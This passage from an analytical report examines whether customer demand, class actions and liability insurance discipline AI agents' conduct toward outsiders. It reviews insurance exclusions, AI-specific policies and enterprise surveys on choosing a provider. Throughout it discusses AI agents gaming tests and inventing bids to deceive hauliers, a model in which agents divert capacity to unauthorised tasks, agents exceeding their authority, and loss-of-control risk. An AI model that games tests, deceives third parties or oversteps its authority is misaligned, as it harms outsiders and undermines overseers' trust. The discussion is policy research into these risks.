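So far the harms have had identifiable victims. Some of the worst harms would fall on everyone at once, and even a company that expects to suffer its full share of them has little reason to pay for prevention. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models this problem mathematically.

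In the model, each company gives an AI agent computing capacity, which the agent splits between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a test. The agent's objective combines the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Pinter cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reminder that one company's agents can damage another's systems.

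Market prices restrain the agents to some degree. When agents divert AI capacity, less is left for companies' staff to work with, so companies want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable. Because the agents care somewhat about profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

This discipline weakens as the common risk grows, on one condition: the loss must hurt profits more than it hurts the agent's score. An agent that has already earned credit for passing a test keeps it even if a disaster later wipes out the company's income. As a disaster becomes likelier, honest work is therefore worth less to the agent compared with cheating, so it cheats more, which makes the disaster likelier still. If the loss cut profits and scores in the same proportion, this spiral would disappear. With it, the same economy can settle in very different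 states. In one of Pinter's numerical examples agents divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. (A third state, at 35%, is unstable.)

Buyers make their own mistake earlier, when they decide how much AI to install. Each buyer foresees what its own agent will do but takes the probability of a common loss as given, because one company among thousands barely affects it. All the buyers reason this way, so together they install more AI than is good for them. In another of Pinter's examples, they choose 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would leave people best off. Pinter also finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to checking agents' work can raise welfare. A single company that made the same shift, or bought a more restrained agent, would pay the whole cost and receive a tiny part of the benefit.

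Pinter's model supports the sceptics less than this may suggest. In its basic version, owners cannot choose between agents or change their agent's goals, so it does not test whether buyers would pick a restrained one. It also has no lawsuits or brands through which a company could suffer for harm it caused. With two industries instead of one, the conclusion about overinvestment can reverse, because expanding AI in one industry can make honest work more valuable in the other. When Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values for the model's parameters, their central estimates implied little diversion and little extra danger from the spiral, at least "for now". The case for coordination depends on the size of the common risk, which we cannot learn from the model.

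### What brands and class actions can do

Defenders of customer demand can fairly reply that bad publicity can cost a business far more than any court judgment, as Air Canada may have found. But publicity works through customers who know whom to blame and can go elsewhere. Tenants rarely know what software set the rent, and they may struggle to avoid RealPage's, which the Council of Economic Advisers estimated was used for nearly one in four flats in larger buildings. Patients insured through an employer cannot easily switch insurers either. RealPage's reputation did suffer among landlords, but they were afraid of being sued alongside it, so a bad reputation among businesses may largely reflect the legal trouble they expect.

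The other reply is that class actions combine many small losses into one large claim. No tenant would go to court over $53 a month, but together tenants won nearly $360 million. They could do this partly because they had all dealt with users of the same software, and their leases recorded what each of them paid. The hauliers would find it harder to bring a class action. If the agent told each of them a different lie, the freight company could argue that every case was different, and American courts allow a class action for damages only when the questions common to all the victims outweigh the individual ones.

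AI agents could make such claims easier because their messages are usually kept in a log, whereas a human negotiator's lies over the telephone usually leave no record. A single instruction behind 10,000 messages would be excellent evidence of a common scheme. A well-advised company might respond by buying a more honest agent. It might also keep fewer logs, or require hauliers to waive their right to join a class action before they can bid. American law generally allows such waivers. The company could not impose one on the owner of a website its agent had damaged, because that owner would have no contract with it.

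## The case for insurers as enforcers, and what their policies say

A freight company that keeps few logs and makes hauliers waive class actions will probably still want liability insurance, and an insurer can ask to see the logs first. Supporters of the third view of customer demand concede that a buyer's general wish to stay out of trouble is too vague to restrain an agent. They argue that the wish becomes a standard of conduct only when an insurer charges more for a badly behaved agent, inspects it, or refuses to cover it. An insurer also sees claims from thousands of companies, so it may learn which agents cause trouble long before any single buyer does.

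### What insurance adds to liability

An insurer charges a premium, usually once a year, and in return promises to pay certain losses up to a limit. The insured company normally pays the first part of each loss, called the retention. Underwriting means deciding whom to insure, at what price and on what conditions. Much of that work aims to contain moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay.

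In the earlier example, restraint cost $40,000 a year and made a $4m harm 1.5 percentage points less likely. A company that bore half the harm therefore saved only $30,000 a year. Suppose that company takes out insurance with a retention of $200,000. If the insurer charges every customer the same premium, restraint saves the company 1.5% of $200,000, or $3,000 a year, so insurance reduces the incentive that the law provided by nine tenths.

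A better insurer would test both agents and charge for the difference. The premium would then fall by $27,000 when the company chose restraint, bringing the total saving back to $30,000. But the company would have saved that much without insurance, and that saving is still less than $40,000. Accurate pricing only passes on the incentive that the law creates. A comment on California's plans for advanced AI, in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), makes the same point: "Insurance likely will not work without liability".

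Insurance can strengthen the incentive to choose a restrained agent when a company is too poor to pay for the harm it does. In the same example, restraint saves a start-up with $1m in assets at most $15,000 a year. If its customers require it to carry $4m of cover, and courts would hold it liable for the whole harm, choosing restraint would lower an accurate premium by $60,000, and the start-up would buy the restrained agent. An insurer with good data can also correct a company that underestimates its own risks.

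Insurers may influence companies more by refusing cover than by raising its price. For many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is in effect prohibited, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. An insurer that covered only well-behaved agents could therefore set a minimum standard even for companies that would never have paid to meet one.

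### Boilers, cars and operating theatres

Supporters of this view point to insurers' long history of rewarding safety. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, begins with Benjamin Franklin, whose fire insurance in Philadelphia rewarded safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sets standards for insuring AI agents, and Trout has worked for it, so all three have a commercial interest in the argument.

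Steam boilers are another often-cited example of insurers enforcing safety. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. The inspections protected workers and passers-by, but owners also had their own reason to listen to the engineers, because an exploding boiler wrecked the factory too. An AI agent that cheats hauliers does no such damage to its owner, so the owner lacks that reason to listen to an insurer.

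*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) gives a longer list of precedents. Its contributors come from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though its lead author works for AIUC. According to the report, injury rates in American industry fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and insurers' inspectors and safety engineers helped. But this happened after the law had settled who was liable for injuries at work and had made employers insure against them.

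Car insurers pushed for safety mainly through publicity. They set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models and publishes ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues credit much of the improvement to redesigns that the ratings prompted. The institute also lobbied for laws requiring airbags. Better designs let regulators raise the legal minimum for safety, and the institute then made its own tests harder.

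Anaesthesia is a closer parallel to harm by an agent, because the doctor's insurer pays for someone else's injury. When premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims to study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid premiums 15–25% lower. Deaths fell from one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say that many people see the project as a major cause. But those patients' families knew which hospital to blame and had losses large enough to sue over, unlike a haulier who loses $40 to an invented bid.

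Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers act as enforcers. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments, because they have better information and lose money when they misjudge a risk. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such accounts overstate what insurers do. Rivals may copy safety research that an insurer pays for, and customers may leave at the next renewal if its demands are tiresome. Raising the price or excluding the risk is often cheaper than changing customers' behaviour.

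Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's new law on advanced models, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards but does not focus on making them liable for harm, and limits financial penalties to $1 million. If the comment to California's working group is right, a law like that gives insurers little to enforce.

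### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of how insurers handle a fast-moving digital risk, and its record is disappointing. It covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses, according to estimates collected by Trout and colleagues, and even insured companies recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach. For years, insurers relied on annual questionnaires, which customers often answered wrongly. Insurers also kept their claims data to themselves, and several major ones did not form a partnership to share it until 2021.

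The best-known success is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making it standard. But insurers seem to have become strict only after losing money. Trout and colleagues suggest that competition for customers kept insurers from insisting on such controls early enough, and that earlier pressure might have reduced the surge of ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

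Scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers have made their customers more secure. Some think ransomware cover has encouraged extortion, because criminals expect an insured victim to pay. In a German survey, however, cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. But businesses that buy this insurance may have been more careful from the start.

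Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. A frank investigation after an incident may produce evidence that the victim's lawyers can use. Trout and colleagues cite cases in which insurers helped customers hide damaging information, and warn that the same could happen with AI. For an outsider, this would be worse than having no insurer, because the danger would remain and the proof would be harder to find.

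### What the exclusions remove

Most insurance coverage for AI agents' mistakes is still unintentional. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in "silent" policies, which neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers had not priced that risk, so they could not have been rewarding restraint.

Many of them are now trying to remove it. American insurers often use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 ISO has offered three optional exclusions for general liability insurance, the cover that businesses commonly hold against claims by the public. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, describes them:

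- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The last category includes defamation and invasion of privacy.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to a separate form of cover, for products and completed work, and removes bodily injury and property damage.

All three define generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. This includes every agent built on a language model. Trout and colleagues complain that the definition doesn't distinguish systems that answer and wait from systems that plan and act, although the dangers differ. The words "arising out of" are also broad. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that a business may lose its cover through even incidental use of an AI tool, and that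 buying the tool from another company may not prevent this.

AI exclusions in liability policies can hurt victims of defamation. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that false claims from Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A smaller company facing such a suit might have relied on its general liability policy. If that policy included CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, the company would have to pay any damages itself, and the victim might go uncompensated if it could not.

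The exclusions matter less for the invented bid. The haulier loses money but suffers no injury or property damage, so general liability insurance would probably not have paid anyway. The freight company would instead claim under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers negligent mistakes in professional services.

A much wider exclusion may apply there. The insurer W.R. Berkley has written what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for E&O, directors and officers, and fiduciary liability insurance. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that it also applies to a company's failure to spot AI content made by others, and to the company's own AI policies and procedures. Lathrop GPM lists chatbot statements,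 which caused Air Canada's trouble, among the things such clauses exclude.

That list also includes claims about inadequate AI controls. A company loses the same cover whether it tested its agent for months or never tested it. An absolute exclusion is useless for enforcing conduct because it applies however the agent behaves.

It is unclear how widely insurers have adopted these clauses. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO exclusions immediately. By July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, reported great interest but did not know how many insurers were using them. State regulators had by then approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to CSIS, citing a report in The Information, but insurers do not have to use the exclusions once they are approved. In November, Lucas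 (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies and that most customers had not checked theirs.

Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal that a sweeping exclusion makes a policy less attractive now that nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. Others may narrow their cover less openly. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes insurers changing definitions and application questions, so that a customer discovers the gap only when it makes a claim. Because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, a single incident may not be covered by any of them.

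CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal". Withdrawal helps outsiders in one way, by ending moral hazard. A company without insurance pays its own damages, so the freight company's saving from restraint rises from $3,000 back to $30,000. But nobody inspects its agent, and a poorer company might not be able to pay a victim at all. Fenwick suggests that companies consider a captive, an insurer a company sets up to cover itself. A captive can smooth the cost of claims over time, but it is an odd enforcer because the company it would have to discipline owns it.

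### What the new policies cover

Other insurers sell affirmative cover, which explicitly covers AI losses. This could enforce restraint if the price or terms depended on how the agent treats outsiders. If they depend only on the customer's computer security and paperwork, outsiders benefit only to the extent that these happen to protect them too.

Testudo's policy covers the haulier's kind of loss most plainly. It pays for financial loss that a third party suffers through negligent errors or misrepresentations in AI output, and for injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and leaked data. Testudo is a coverholder, which means that insurers in the Lloyd's of London market have authorised it to write policies for them. Before its launch, it promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits". It planned to offer brokers reports on their clients' exposure and to monitor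 AI lawsuits. This would help it learn who gets sued, but not how a particular agent behaves. It also decided to turn away AI developers, and vendors that customise existing models, however well their agents behave.

Coalition, a cyber insurer, added AI wording to its existing policies in December 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), one addition covers AI-generated content on the same basis as any other published content, such as when it disparages a competitor. A competitor that sues would then face a business with insurance to help pay damages. But the coverage doesn't reward a business for using an agent that checks its facts. Coalition argues that cyber and technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance should cover AI liability explicitly, rather than leaving it to a separate policy.

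Another of Coalition's additions, for small and medium-sized businesses, pays regulatory penalties for failing to disclose that customers are talking to a chatbot. Larger companies can buy cover for a wider range of AI penalties where the law permits. Both additions could make fines less of a deterrent.

Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized American businesses, has written a policy specifically for agents, on sale from 1 January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", such as when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, produces inaccurate or unsafe output, or discriminates. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy covers the customer's own losses and claims over discrimination, copyright, injury and property damage. It may also cover some fines and punitive damages, which are meant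 to punish the wrongdoer.

Cowbell does look at the agents. According to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026), Cowbell scores applicants on observability (how well the business monitors its AI tools), autonomy (what the tools have authority to do) and governance (what controls apply). A business that scores well is less likely to harm anyone, including outsiders. But an agent with modest authority, complete logs and a signed policy on its use could still lie to hauliers. Cowbell's examples of claims involve duplicate payments, wrong quotes to customers and wrong tax returns for clients. In each, the agent's mistake costs the deployer money or angers the deployer's customers.

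Armilla, another Lloyd's coverholder, makes testing part of the product. When it launched its cover in 2025, it planned to assess a model first and to pay if the model later performed worse than expected. Armilla therefore has a reason to examine the model itself, which most insurers lack. But because the cover is triggered by a decline in performance, it would not pay for an agent that misled one haulier in ten during the assessment and continued to do so at the same rate.

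AIUC has gone furthest in defining what an insurer should check. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of agents in business use. To earn a certificate, an agent must reach set scores in standardised tests, which are run every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks, and find that only AIUC-1 sets performance benchmarks. They disclose that three of them work for AIUC, and say that other contributors checked the comparison for fairness. They also admit that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome than the alternatives, and that its frequent changes make it somewhat hard to keep up with.

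AIUC-1's rules on hallucination, the confident invention of false facts, show how such a standard might help outsiders. The standard calls for groundedness filters, which check an agent's statements against its sources. A filter on outgoing messages could catch an invented bid, because no document would support it. But the standard also calls for citations that users can see, which suggests it is mainly meant to protect the person relying on the agent, who in the freight company's case already knows there is no rival bid.

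Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that had just raised $10 million, plans to continuously monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That could be real enforcement, depending on which decisions Harbor counts as bad. If Harbor pays only for claims, it has no financial reason to block a lie that never leads to a claim.

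Older types of insurance are changing more slowly. An expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* says insurers are starting to look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients, limits on putting sensitive data into public models, and logs of AI output. He calls the trend "directional rather than formalized". Logs can help a victim prove a case. Human review can catch lies, but the review he describes covers messages to clients, whom a company already has the most reason to treat well.

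The announced terms of the Testudo, Coalition and Cowbell policies do not link price or cover to an agent's honesty with outsiders. Armilla and AIUC are closer to doing so, because they test the agent and could add a measure of honesty. Few companies are subject to any of this yet, since Fenwick reports that affirmative products are not widely adopted. Interest is broader. In a Geneva Association survey cited by Trout and colleagues, over 90% of business leaders saw a need for insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But that insurance protects against claims, and a company can want such protection whether or not it wants a restrained agent.

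### Could an insurer price restraint?

Trout and colleagues think insurers can make AI agents insurable at a much larger scale, with total cover for a single enterprise reaching billions of dollars by 2030. They propose that insurers pool data on incidents, agree on definitions, test agents before and during the policy, and investigate what went wrong after a claim. Governments would require companies to disclose severe incidents. The part most relevant to restraint is the proposed price, which in simplified form is

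premium = (severity × probability × usage × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Underwriters would estimate the upper range of severity, the cost of an incident, by red teaming: attacking the agent to see how badly it can fail. They would estimate probability by running the agent on realistic tasks and counting failures, because past claims go out of date too quickly. They would also adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that many customers suffer a loss at once.

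Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sends 500,000 messages a year, one in a million leads to a successful claim, and the average claim costs $60,000. The expected loss is $30,000 a year. If the insurer raises that figure by 32% for adjustments and sets a profit margin of 10% of the premium, the premium is $44,000. A more honest agent that halved the number of claims would reduce the premium to $22,000, giving the company that uses it a clear reason to prefer it.

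However, the formula counts claims rather than victims, so if none of the cheated hauliers sues, their $400,000 loss adds nothing to the premium. Trout and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that existing databases of AI incidents include diffuse harms that don't interest insurers because nobody can sue over them. The sceptics' main objection to customer demand therefore also applies to insurers.

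Where victims do sue, it looks feasible for insurers to base premiums on a model's conduct. Researchers recently tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability and age, and the results differed greatly between companies. Trout and colleagues attribute the differences to safeguards. Book authors are outsiders with valuable rights and a record of suing, so an insurer could reasonably charge less for a model that does not reproduce their books. Large discounts have precedents. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security.

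One proposal could weaken this incentive. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model, including its hallucinations. Their reason is that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on, so one defective model could produce thousands of claims at once. But providers train much of an agent's restraint, or lack of it, into that model. An insurer that excludes these losses has less reason to care which model a customer chooses, and would base its premiums mostly on the controls around the model. The customer would bear the excluded losses or try to recover them from the provider under their contract.

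The exclusion would also be hard to apply. To find out whether a false statement came from the model or from the customer's setup, an investigator might have to run the same prompts on the bare model and examine the customer's data and instructions. Trout and colleagues admit that few claims will be large enough to justify the work. They say the exclusion would be effectively unenforceable without detailed logs.

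Their suggested questions for underwriters don't directly address honesty toward outsiders either. They cover whether the agent deals with customers, how independently it acts, who supervises it, and what safeguards and incident plans the company has. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers might one day track agents' tendencies to flatter, cooperate or defect, to predict how large groups of agents will behave. A measure of how agents treat strangers would fit easily into that work, but it is still a research idea.

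Underwriters may not yet know which customers deserve a discount. In a survey of Lloyd's Market Association members, nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues call this a "significant disconnect". The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature" and insurers may have selected the better-run companies, as Trout and colleagues partly concede. Still, an underwriter who believes most customers manage AI risk well enough has little reason to inspect them.

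Insurance could increase the total harm to outsiders by encouraging companies to use more agents. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making each firm's decisions. They ran the simulation three times with insurance available and three times without. When firms could buy insurance, 84.38% of them ended up using AI, compared with 74.97% when they could not, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33.

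The simulation also held moral hazard constant, so it could not show whether insurers make firms more or less careful. If each simulated agent had behaved the same with and without insurance, outsiders would have faced about an eighth more agents with insurance, and presumably about an eighth more harm. Outsiders are better off only if enforcement reduces the harm per agent enough to more than offset that increase.

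### Losses too large to insure

Today's standalone policies have limits of up to $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider one or two orders of magnitude too low for the largest deployments. Cowbell says its Prime One, a cyber policy that also covers AI incidents and is meant for companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion, has a limit of $10 million. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same for a $50 million disaster as for a $50 billion one, so it will not pay for precautions that matter only in the larger case.

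Insurers have also stopped covering a risk during a crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they excluded terrorism from many policies, so airlines and builders could not meet the insurance requirements in their loans. Major construction projects stopped and aircraft stayed on the ground until governments intervened. If insurers did the same after an AI disaster, companies that relied on them to inspect agents would lose both their coverage and those inspections.

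Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, among which they count an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI. To cover the larger ones, they look to catastrophe bonds, a fund in which the leading AI companies would insure one another, and government support. One model is the American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs both. No such scheme exists for AI, and Anthropic has warned that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic loss.

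## Do companies choose AI providers for safety? Surveys, spending and incidents

Hardly any companies yet have an insurer that charges them based on how their agents treat strangers, so their choice of provider is a more direct sign of what they want. Researchers can ask managers why they chose a provider, add up what companies spend, or watch whether customers leave after a provider's agents cause harm. Survey answers are the weakest evidence, because managers can say that safety comes first without giving anything up for it. Spending shows which providers companies are willing to pay for but not why, since the safest model may also write the best code. Departures after an incident would be the most convincing evidence, because a scandal can suddenly damage a provider's reputation while its prices and its models' abilities stay the same.

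### What buyers say

In a 2024 survey, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, asked companies why they had moved to a new model. The most common reason was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%), according to a passage that Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted on a blog. Newsio's *Business spending on AI surged 500% this year to $13.8 billion* (2024) reports that the sample was 600 IT decision-makers at companies with 50 or more employees.

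The true ranking could easily be different, because the margin of error on each figure would be about four points even if all 600 answered the question. The four figures add up to 173%, so companies could give several reasons. Two of these, performance and expanded capabilities, are nearly the same. Depending on how many companies chose both, between 42% and 83% switched for a better model. "Security and safety" combines two concerns that need to be measured separately here. A manager who worried only about leaks of the company's own data would have chosen it, and so would one who worried that an AI agent would cheat suppliers.

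A year later, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers at large enterprises and venture-backed start-ups, and concluded instead that they switch models for performance, not price. Menlo did not mention safety in its explanation. Over the previous year, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had changed nothing, and 11% had switched providers. That 11% is about 17 respondents, which is very few for a general claim about why companies switch providers.

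The apparent drop in buyers' concern about safety between the two surveys may reflect a difference in who answered them. The first survey's respondents were IT managers, who take the blame for a leak, while the second's were people who build products with the models and see their weak answers. A company probably employs both, and its choice of provider may depend on which of them signs the contract.

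The best-known recent survey comes from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report the answers of 100 senior executives at Global 2000 companies with revenue of at least $500 million. They warn that the sample was not random and may overrepresent companies that are advanced in AI. The executives said they had adopted Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis because the models had improved so quickly since late 2024. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey were running one of its two most advanced models of the time, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, while 46% of OpenAI's customers were running its latest, GPT-5.2. Wang and colleagues conclude that Anthropic wins its customers through research.

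Trust is one reason 65% of the companies prefer to buy from an established supplier when it offers a suitable AI product. They also cite integration with their existing systems and simpler procurement. About 80% are now comfortable using models hosted by their developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. Some of those who prefer closed models, which only the developer can alter, give data security as a reason.

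Like the customers who praised Claude's security, these buyers trust the supplier to look after them. That trust isn't evidence of how the supplier's agents treat outsiders. The preference for incumbents could even work against restraint if a company takes its existing supplier's agent without comparing how different agents behave.

### Two investors, two market leaders

The two firms disagree about which AI provider leads in enterprise spending, and each firm's figures favor the company it has invested in. Menlo's report for late 2025, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), puts Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. Wang and colleagues put OpenAI's share at about 56%. They found OpenAI's models in production at 78% of the companies surveyed and Anthropic's at 44%.

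The surveys took place within a couple of months of each other, so timing cannot explain the gap. Some of it comes from differences in which buyers they covered. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that sell coding tools, which use models heavily and often prefer Claude. Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at American enterprises, but weighted the answers by the scale of each "enterprise and startup application". It also estimated spending from the share of their work that respondents sent to each model through an API, which lets a company's software call a model. This measure would give less weight to a big company that buys ready-made chat assistants for its staff and builds little of its own.

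But leaving out buyers can explain only part of the gap. If the companies that a16z covered spent $100 million on models, $56 million of it with OpenAI, total spending would have to be about $207 million for OpenAI's share of the whole market to be 27%. The buyers that a16z left out would have to spend more than those it included, and spend none of it with OpenAI. Differences in what the firms counted, errors in their samples and some wishful thinking probably account for the rest.

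Both firms checked their results against outside figures. Wang and colleagues cite the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, in which around 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic. This supports a16z's figures for how many companies use each provider, but not its spending figure, because the panel counts a company that tries a model once the same as one that relies on it. Estimates of the market's total size are even less certain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025, including Menlo's $37 billion, and finds that the highest is 40 times the lowest, partly because they cover different regions and products.

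Payment records do not rely on survey answers. Ramp, a company whose data include businesses' card spending, counts a business as an AI user if it paid for an AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's figure for September 2026, 55.9% of businesses, with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. The two figures cover different populations, so the gap does not show that anyone exaggerated. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports that, on Ramp's count, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026. By contrast, the executives in a16z's survey forecast that OpenAI would take 53% of their AI spending in 2026 and Anthropic 18%, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Ramp's customers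 are different companies, so the executives' forecast may still prove right for their own.

All the shares from 2025 are also becoming outdated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts this year's spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the entire market a year earlier. Menlo's website displays the report beneath a message congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing.

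### Does Anthropic's share reflect its safety?

If Menlo's figures are right, Anthropic leads. VentureBeat, like many others, concludes from them that companies pick Claude because it is more predictable, not because it is smarter, and that it is more predictable because Anthropic takes safety seriously. But one customer it quotes, Simon Smith of the marketing agency Klick Health, kept returning to Claude for business writing after finding GPT-5.2 "more mechanical than its predecessor". His complaint is about prose style, which may be a good reason to choose a model but has little to do with safety in any sense.

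Tully and colleagues at Menlo, which produced the figures, instead attribute Anthropic's rise to coding, and estimate that the company holds 54% of the coding market against OpenAI's 21%. By a rough calculation, if coding made up 30% of all spending on models, Anthropic's share of the rest would be about 34% and OpenAI's about 30%. If coding made up 39%, each would have about 31% of the rest, and Anthropic's whole lead would come from coding. This calculation assumes that Menlo's coding and overall shares measure the same kind of spending, which is only approximately true.

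Customers also move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. Menlo found in 2025 that within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users were on the new Sonnet model, and the share on Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. A company that chose models mainly for their record of good behaviour would wait for that record to build up, since a month is hardly enough time to learn how a model behaves toward people outside the company.

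The revenue figure is compatible with demand for safety but doesn't establish it. Customers may upgrade quickly because earlier models behaved well and they trust the provider more than any particular model. A company can't tell from a brochure whether the next version will be honest, but it may know that Anthropic tests for dishonesty. However, a customer interested only in better code would upgrade just as fast.

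Other explanations for Anthropic's lead don't depend on safety or superior code. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the lead largely to the company's early focus on business customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) points to switching costs. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software, so replacing it involves much more than choosing another model. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs last. A company could therefore stay with Anthropic even after all its original reasons for choosing it, including safety, no longer applied.

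Price matters too, although Menlo found in 2025 that buyers of the best models mostly ignored it. By June 2026, investors were worrying about customers' bills. A consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, called the risk that enterprises would switch to cheaper models "existential". Customers who switch to save money may still value safety, but there is evidently a limit to what they will pay for it.

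The third quarter of 2026 offers a better test, because Anthropic's models lost some of their appeal while the company largely kept its reputation for safety. Revenue reached $17 billion, but quarterly growth fell to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period of weaker practical quality compared with rivals, saying that users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Other suggested causes are a seasonal dip and problems with data retention in Claude Fable.

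If safety had been the main attraction, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. The data retention problem concerns the customer's own information, so it fits the sceptics' view that buyers notice a risk when they are exposed to it themselves. But Mowshowitz is a commentator interpreting a single quarter, and growth of 144% in three months was never going to last.

These market shares are limited evidence about agents. Tully and colleagues found that only 16% of enterprise deployments in 2025 were true agents, which plan, act and adjust to what happens. Most of the rest followed a fixed sequence of steps. Ramp's researchers think close supervision is still normal. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that if agents were working around the clock, companies' use of AI would be spreading into the weekend. Instead, use stays steady through the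 working week and falls sharply at the weekend, like other company spending.

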